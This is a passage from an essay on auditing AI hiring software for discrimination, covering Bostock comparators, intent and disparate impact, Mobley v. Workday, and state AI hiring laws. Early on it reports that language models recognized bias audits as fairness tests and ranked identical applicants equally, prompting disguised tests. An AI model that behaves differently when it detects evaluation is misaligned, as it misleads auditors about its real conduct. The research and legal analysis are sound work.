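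The rankings also showed a flaw in the usual design. When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

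Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by asking the models to rank applicants of different quality together. Across many rankings, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each position in the list, so the researchers could still isolate the effect of race. The models now described the request as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time. Being listed first raised an applicant by about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any difference between racial groups.

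One follow-up test shows how easily matching can fail. Rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, with a difference of 0.32 points in one version. But the test used a smaller sample, in which the applications with Black names were weaker. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

For recent large models, Gao and colleagues' results differ from Vohra and Ravikiran's by only a percentage point or two. The larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found came from older models and more detailed prompts. Neither of the 2026 audits described a company's culture or told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants, so neither shows whether newer models would treat them equally under those conditions. An employer should test the model with the prompts it actually uses.

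### Signals other than names

Removing names from applications does not remove every signal of group membership. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés that listed the same languages for every group, and nine models still inferred applicants' backgrounds from the remaining text about 76 percent of the time overall.

Other signals can be harder to interpret than names because they may also be qualifications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), résumés meant to suggest a Tamil woman list Tamil as a language, along with activities such as Indian dance and temple volunteering. An employer with Tamil-speaking customers could reasonably value the language. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over membership in minority organizations because they thought memberships would convey more than race.

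Karvonen and Marks replaced names with affiliations with historically Black colleges, such as Howard, or mostly white ones, such as Georgetown. The models they tested favored applicants from the historically Black colleges, which might have reflected the colleges' reputations. To check whether the preference was instead about race, the researchers used a separate set of texts, which stated or implied a person's race, to find a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with race. Neutralizing that pattern greatly reduced the preference, which suggests that the models had treated the colleges largely as signals of race.

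### Whether to change Susan too

Suppose an auditor wants to test hiring software for the kind of discrimination at issue in *Bostock*. An applicant named Karen mentions "my wife, Susan" in her cover letter, a name taken from the holiday party example in Justice Gorsuch's opinion. The auditor can change Karen to Kevin and leave Susan in the letter, or change both names, so that Kevin mentions a husband named Steven.

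Suppose that the software would give this résumé 70 points, but deducts 3 if the applicant is a woman and 8 if the applicant has a spouse of the same sex. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65:

| | Wife, Susan | Husband, Steven |
|---|---|---|
| Karen | 59, rejected | 67, interviewed |
| Kevin | 70, interviewed | 62, rejected |

If the auditor changes only Karen's sex, the letter comes from Kevin, who also has a wife named Susan. Karen and Kevin are both attracted to women, so this is the comparison the Bostock majority made. The software rejects Karen and accepts Kevin, so Karen's sex is a but-for cause of her rejection.

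If the auditor changes both names, the letter comes from Kevin, who has a husband named Steven. Karen and Kevin are then both gay, which is the comparison the employers in *Bostock* wanted. The software rejects them both, so her sex makes no difference to the decision on this comparison, and the audit would pass software that rejects every gay applicant with this résumé. The Court instead changed only the employee's sex, so an auditor who wants to apply *Bostock* should change only the applicant's name and leave Susan in the letter.

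The second test can still find ordinary sex bias. It shows that Karen scores 3 points less than a gay man, which would matter if the cutoff were 60. For Karen, the majority's comparison adds the two deductions together, giving a gap of 11 points. For Kevin, who has a husband, the deductions partly cancel, so changing his sex raises the score by only 5 points, from 62 to 67. The average of 11 and 5 is 8, the deduction for a same-sex spouse, and half the difference between them is 3, the deduction for being a woman. An auditor who submits all four letters can therefore separate the two biases.

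Tilcsik's experiment made a third comparison, between gay men and straight men. In the table, this means changing only Kevin's spouse, which isolates the 8-point deduction. But this comparison can't replace the majority's, because an employer who rejected everyone attracted to men, women included, would also reject gay men and accept straight men.

The choice of signal can also change the comparator without the auditor noticing. Suppose Karen's letter mentions a lesbian and gay alumni group instead of Susan, and the software scores membership the same way as having a same-sex spouse. Changing Karen to Kevin then makes the applicant a gay man, who scores 62, whereas the same edit to the letter that mentioned Susan made the applicant a straight man, who scored 70. Two auditors who each changed only the applicant's name would reach opposite conclusions. The auditor whose letter mentions the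 group would also have to remove that mention to make the majority's comparison.

The Swedish experiment comes close to the four-letter design because it includes men and women, each with either a husband or a wife. But the gay and lesbian applicants also volunteered for an LGBT rights organization and had helped organize Stockholm Pride, while the straight applicants volunteered for the Red Cross. Comparing Erik and his husband with Maria and her husband, as the majority would, therefore changes the volunteer work as well as the applicant's sex. Ahmed and colleagues used several signals to make orientation clear, but an auditor applying *Bostock* should keep the volunteer work the same in all four letters.

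The auditor also needs a control, because the software might react to the name Susan and not to the marriage. The auditor could write another set of letters in which Susan or Steven is the applicant's former manager. If changing the manager's name moves the score as much as changing the spouse's, the software is not responding to orientation.

*Bostock* also protects transgender workers, and testing for discrimination against them requires a different audit. An auditor could vary only the sex identified at birth, as Gorsuch does, by submitting two applications under the name Anna, one with a diploma issued to Andrew and the other with a diploma issued to Alice. Both applicants have changed their first names, so the applications differ only in the sex that the earlier name suggests.

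Pronouns would be a less precise signal. Kline and colleagues listed "they/them" on some résumés and pronouns that matched the applicant's name on others. Contact rates fell by about 1.0 percentage point with "they/them" and 1.4 points with matching pronouns, and neither drop was clearly more than chance. If the drops are real, employers may have been reacting to any listed pronouns, regardless of what they suggested about the applicant's gender identity.

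## Intent and disparate impact: when a failed test makes an employer liable

Suppose Karen's cover letter mentions her wife, Susan. An employer's hiring software gives her 62 points, 3 below the cutoff for an interview. An auditor changes her name to Kevin, leaves Susan in the letter and gets a score of 70, because the software deducts 8 points from anyone with a spouse of the same sex. The software learned the deduction from the decisions of past recruiters, some of whom avoided gay applicants. Nobody planned it, and nobody at the company has noticed it.

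Under the *Bostock* majority's comparison, Karen's sex is a but-for cause of her low score. That alone doesn't make her employer liable for disparate treatment, which also requires intent and an action that Title VII covers. The employers in *Bostock* did not dispute why they had fired the workers, but Karen's employer has no such reason for its decision. Its recruiters can truthfully say that they interview everyone who scores at least 65.

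Under the lower standard in section 703(m), Karen would only have to show that sex was a motivating factor, but someone must still have had that motive.

### Whose intent counts

The leading US case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let him sue for disparate impact but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred his race from his degree from a historically Black college and his age from his graduation year, but she found that he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She allowed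 him to bring the intentional discrimination claims again if he found evidence of intent.

A developer might discriminate intentionally through its choice of inputs. A developer who gives the software cover letters in order to find and exclude gay applicants is discriminating intentionally, like the banks that chose neighborhoods for their racial makeup. At a hearing, Lin described a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin pointed out that nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was.

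This approach doesn't help Karen, because her developer included cover letters to see how well applicants write. The letters also reveal who is gay, but the developer didn't choose them for that reason.

Karen could argue instead that the employer formed the necessary intent when it kept using the software after learning about the problem. Mobley made a similar argument about Workday's awareness of its tools' effects. Lin rejected it because the appeals court's precedents require more than an employer being "merely aware of the adverse consequences" for a protected group.

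That precedent fits an employer who keeps an eight-year experience requirement knowing that it excludes more women than men. It fits Karen's case less well, because her auditor found that the software penalizes a woman, but not a man, for having a wife. An employer who reads that report and changes nothing is deliberately applying a rule that treats one sex worse for something accepted in the other, which the *Bostock* majority counted as intent. This is probably Karen's best argument, but it covers only rejections after the employer received the report, and it gives employers a reason not to commission audits.

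A broader theory would treat the software's rule as the employer's own, whether or not anyone knows what the rule is. The employer meant to use the software, and the software treats Karen worse than a man with a wife, so the employer would be liable from the first rejection. This fits applicants' experience, since they lose the same interview whether or not anyone has studied the software. It would also bring US law close to the British rule on direct discrimination, which requires no intent.

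*Bostock* does not support extending the theory that far. In Gorsuch's holiday party example, the employer had decided to fire gay employees, whereas an employer who doesn't know about an 8-point deduction has made no such decision.

The past recruiters did have a motive, and a plaintiff could try to attribute it to the employer today. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about hostility to military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor sets out to get someone fired and an unbiased colleague does the firing. The software similarly passes on the recruiters' bias. But the supervisor in *Staub* acted against a particular employee, whereas the past recruiters had never heard of Karen. They may also have left before the company bought the software, so a court would have to extend the precedent considerably.

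### Running the software again

Causation is easier to investigate when software, rather than a manager, made the decision. An expert can resubmit Karen's application with one change and repeat the test as often as necessary, whereas a manager who is asked whether he would have interviewed Kevin may forget, guess or lie.

The expert needs the version of the software that scored Karen, with the settings her employer used. If the vendor has since retrained the software, a test of the current version is weak evidence about her rejection. If the software ranks applicants against each other, the expert also needs the other applications, because Kevin's rank depends on who else applied.

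Some software also gives different answers to the same question. Suppose it rejects Karen in 60 of 100 runs and Kevin in 40. Whether her sex made the difference depends on how often Kevin would have been accepted in the runs that rejected Karen. If the same random draws apply to both, the software rejects her on 60 draws and accepts him on 60. Between 20 and 60 draws must fall in both groups, so the chance that her sex made the difference is anywhere from one third to certainty. In a civil case she has to show that it more likely than not did, and these figures don't settle that. An expert who can replay the same draws for both applications can count how many of the draws that reject Karen accept Kevin.

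Human review adds another step between the software's output and the hiring decision. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and gives it a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If recruiters open only the applications marked "strong" or "good", a lower label is enough to reject an applicant. If they read every application, a plaintiff has to show that the label influenced them, for example with records of how often they interviewed similar applicants with different labels.

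Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Workday told the court the plaintiffs had the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison could miss a large effect. If a feature cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 4 percent to 2 percent, 98 applications in 100 would fail instead of 96, and a list of rejections would look much the same. A useful test would compare interview rates for similar applicants with the feature on and off.

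Getting the evidence may be the hardest part for plaintiffs. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) summarizes an order of May 29, 2026, in which a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its internal bias tests from the people suing it. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned its bias testing.

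The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. The court found that Workday did not control the data because its contracts give customers ownership of it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

Plaintiffs who can submit applications themselves can run an audit like the résumé experiments. If hundreds of matched pairs show the same gap, that is good evidence the software responds to sex, although it doesn't prove why Karen in particular was unsuccessful. An audit can also help separate the vendor's influence from the employer's. An expert could run the same applications under many employers' settings, and a gap that appeared under all of them would probably come from the software they share.

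Counterfactual fairness is less useful as evidence of disparate treatment. Software may fail the test only because Maria lost two years of work to childcare, which doesn't show that the employer treated her worse because of her sex. But in a disparate impact case, a causal model could help identify which input produces a disparity.

### Disparate impact step by step

Most claims about proxies depend on disparate impact because they involve neutral rules that nobody adopted in order to exclude a group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software deducts points for career gaps. It passes 500 men and 300 women. A court would consider the claim in three steps:

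1. **Disparity and cause.** The women's pass rate is 60 percent of the men's, well below the 80 percent that federal guidelines from 1978 use as a rule of thumb. An expert then removes the deduction and runs the software again. If 510 men and 480 women now pass, the difference falls from 200 to 30, so the deduction accounts for most of it.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer then has to justify the deduction. Evidence that people with gaps perform worse in these jobs would help much more than evidence that the software predicts whom managers used to hire.
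3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** Even then, the women can win if the employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative, such as a skills test that predicts performance equally well and passes 480 men and 450 women.

Software makes it easier to search for alternatives, because an expert can train many versions and compare their accuracy and pass rates. But section 703(l) still prohibits adding points to women's test scores.

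A particular practice can be hard to identify in a model with thousands of inputs. Judge Lin let Mobley's claim proceed because she found Workday's use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants specific enough. Section 703(k) also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the worker shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis.

A worker can win a disparate impact claim under Title VII without proving intent. The remedies can include back pay or an order to change the practice, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

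Karen has a further problem if the deduction for a same-sex spouse causes 40 men and 40 women to fail. The deduction then creates no disparity between the sexes, even though all 80 would have passed under *Bostock*'s comparison, which changes only the person's own sex.

Karen could ask a court to compare gay applicants with straight ones, arguing that a burden on gay people is a disparate impact "on the basis of sex". The argument has some force after *Bostock*, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question, and its ruling focused on individuals, while disparate impact law begins by comparing groups. If the court rejected her argument, she could lose under both parts of Title VII because nobody intended the deduction and it burdens men and women equally. A state law that protects sexual orientation by name, as California's does, would let her make the comparison directly.

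### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley sued Workday, which sells the software, rather than the employers who rejected him. Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. In the 2024 order, Lin held that a software vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

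The agency theory doesn't cover all hiring software. In Lin's example, an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out all applicants over forty. The spreadsheet company is not an agent, because its product only carries out the employer's instructions. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do more, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had made the decision.

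The largest part of the case so far is Mobley's claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The same district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed him to invite others to join it. People aged forty or over can join if they have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period.

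Lin held that applicants don't have to prove they were qualified to join the group, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. That standard is easier to meet than a but-for test for each job, although qualifications could still affect who receives damages. Workday also argued that any disparity might reflect the preferences of individual employers. Lin replied that evidence common to the whole group could show how much of the disparity came from those preferences and how much came from Workday's algorithms. She allowed Workday to challenge the group again once there was more evidence.

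The plaintiffs were slow to gather that evidence. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (January 2026), Lin wrote that Workday's submissions strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not subpoenaed any of them. She postponed the deadline for seeking a class action, partly because Workday had not finished producing documents either.

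Lin's later rulings let most of the case proceed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes a March 6, 2026 order in which Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law gives job applicants no right to sue for disparate impact. In the same order, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the plaintiff had not explained how the software could detect those conditions. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page reported in July that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

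Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that an order of June 22 revived the disability claim. The plaintiff now alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. By then the case had four named plaintiffs and also included sex discrimination claims under Title VII and claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California law. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

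On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Its main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny, are that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, that two different companies built the disputed features, that each customer configures them separately, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on causation. The expert had no data on applicants' ages.

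That last point could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who eventually have to show that the software causes a disparity by age. They might be able to estimate age from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025 for identifying people to notify. Even if they prove a disparity, employers have an easier defense under the age law than under Title VII, because an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

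Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far mainly establish that the law allows such claims and that a vendor can be the defendant.

### Federal enforcement and state law

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but federal policy has since changed. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 instructed federal agencies to reduce or end their use of disparate impact theories. The EEOC gave such cases lower priority and removed its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring from its website.

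The commission went further in 2026, voting on October 8 to rescind 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The commission also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule.

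An executive order can't repeal section 703(k), and workers can still sue, as Mobley's case shows. But rejected applicants rarely know how software scored them, so they lose a good deal when the agency that can investigate steps back. They may also lose data, because the EEOC voted in July to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workforce. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) opposes that decision. In discovery in May, the magistrate judge ordered Workday to hand over its own EEO-1 documents because they could show whether it knew of disparities when it used its own tools.

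State law has therefore become more important. California's employment discrimination law does not depend on federal enforcement. Maatman and colleagues report that Lin let plaintiffs use it against Workday because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that reasoning, an applicant in another state may be able to use California law. Regulations in force since October 1, 2025, apply the law to automated decision systems. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years, and they make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defense. An employer that cites its tests in its defense will probably have to disclose them, which makes it less attractive to keep them privileged.

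Colorado's 2024 AI statute took a broader approach. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed the statute's effective date to June 30, 2026, and debate over its content continued, so the 2024 text may not reflect what employers must do now.

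Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. That would stop Karen's employer from blaming the software, but it does not by itself remove the need to prove intent.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission bias audits, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity. Karen's software could pass an audit because it rejects gay men and lesbians in equal numbers.
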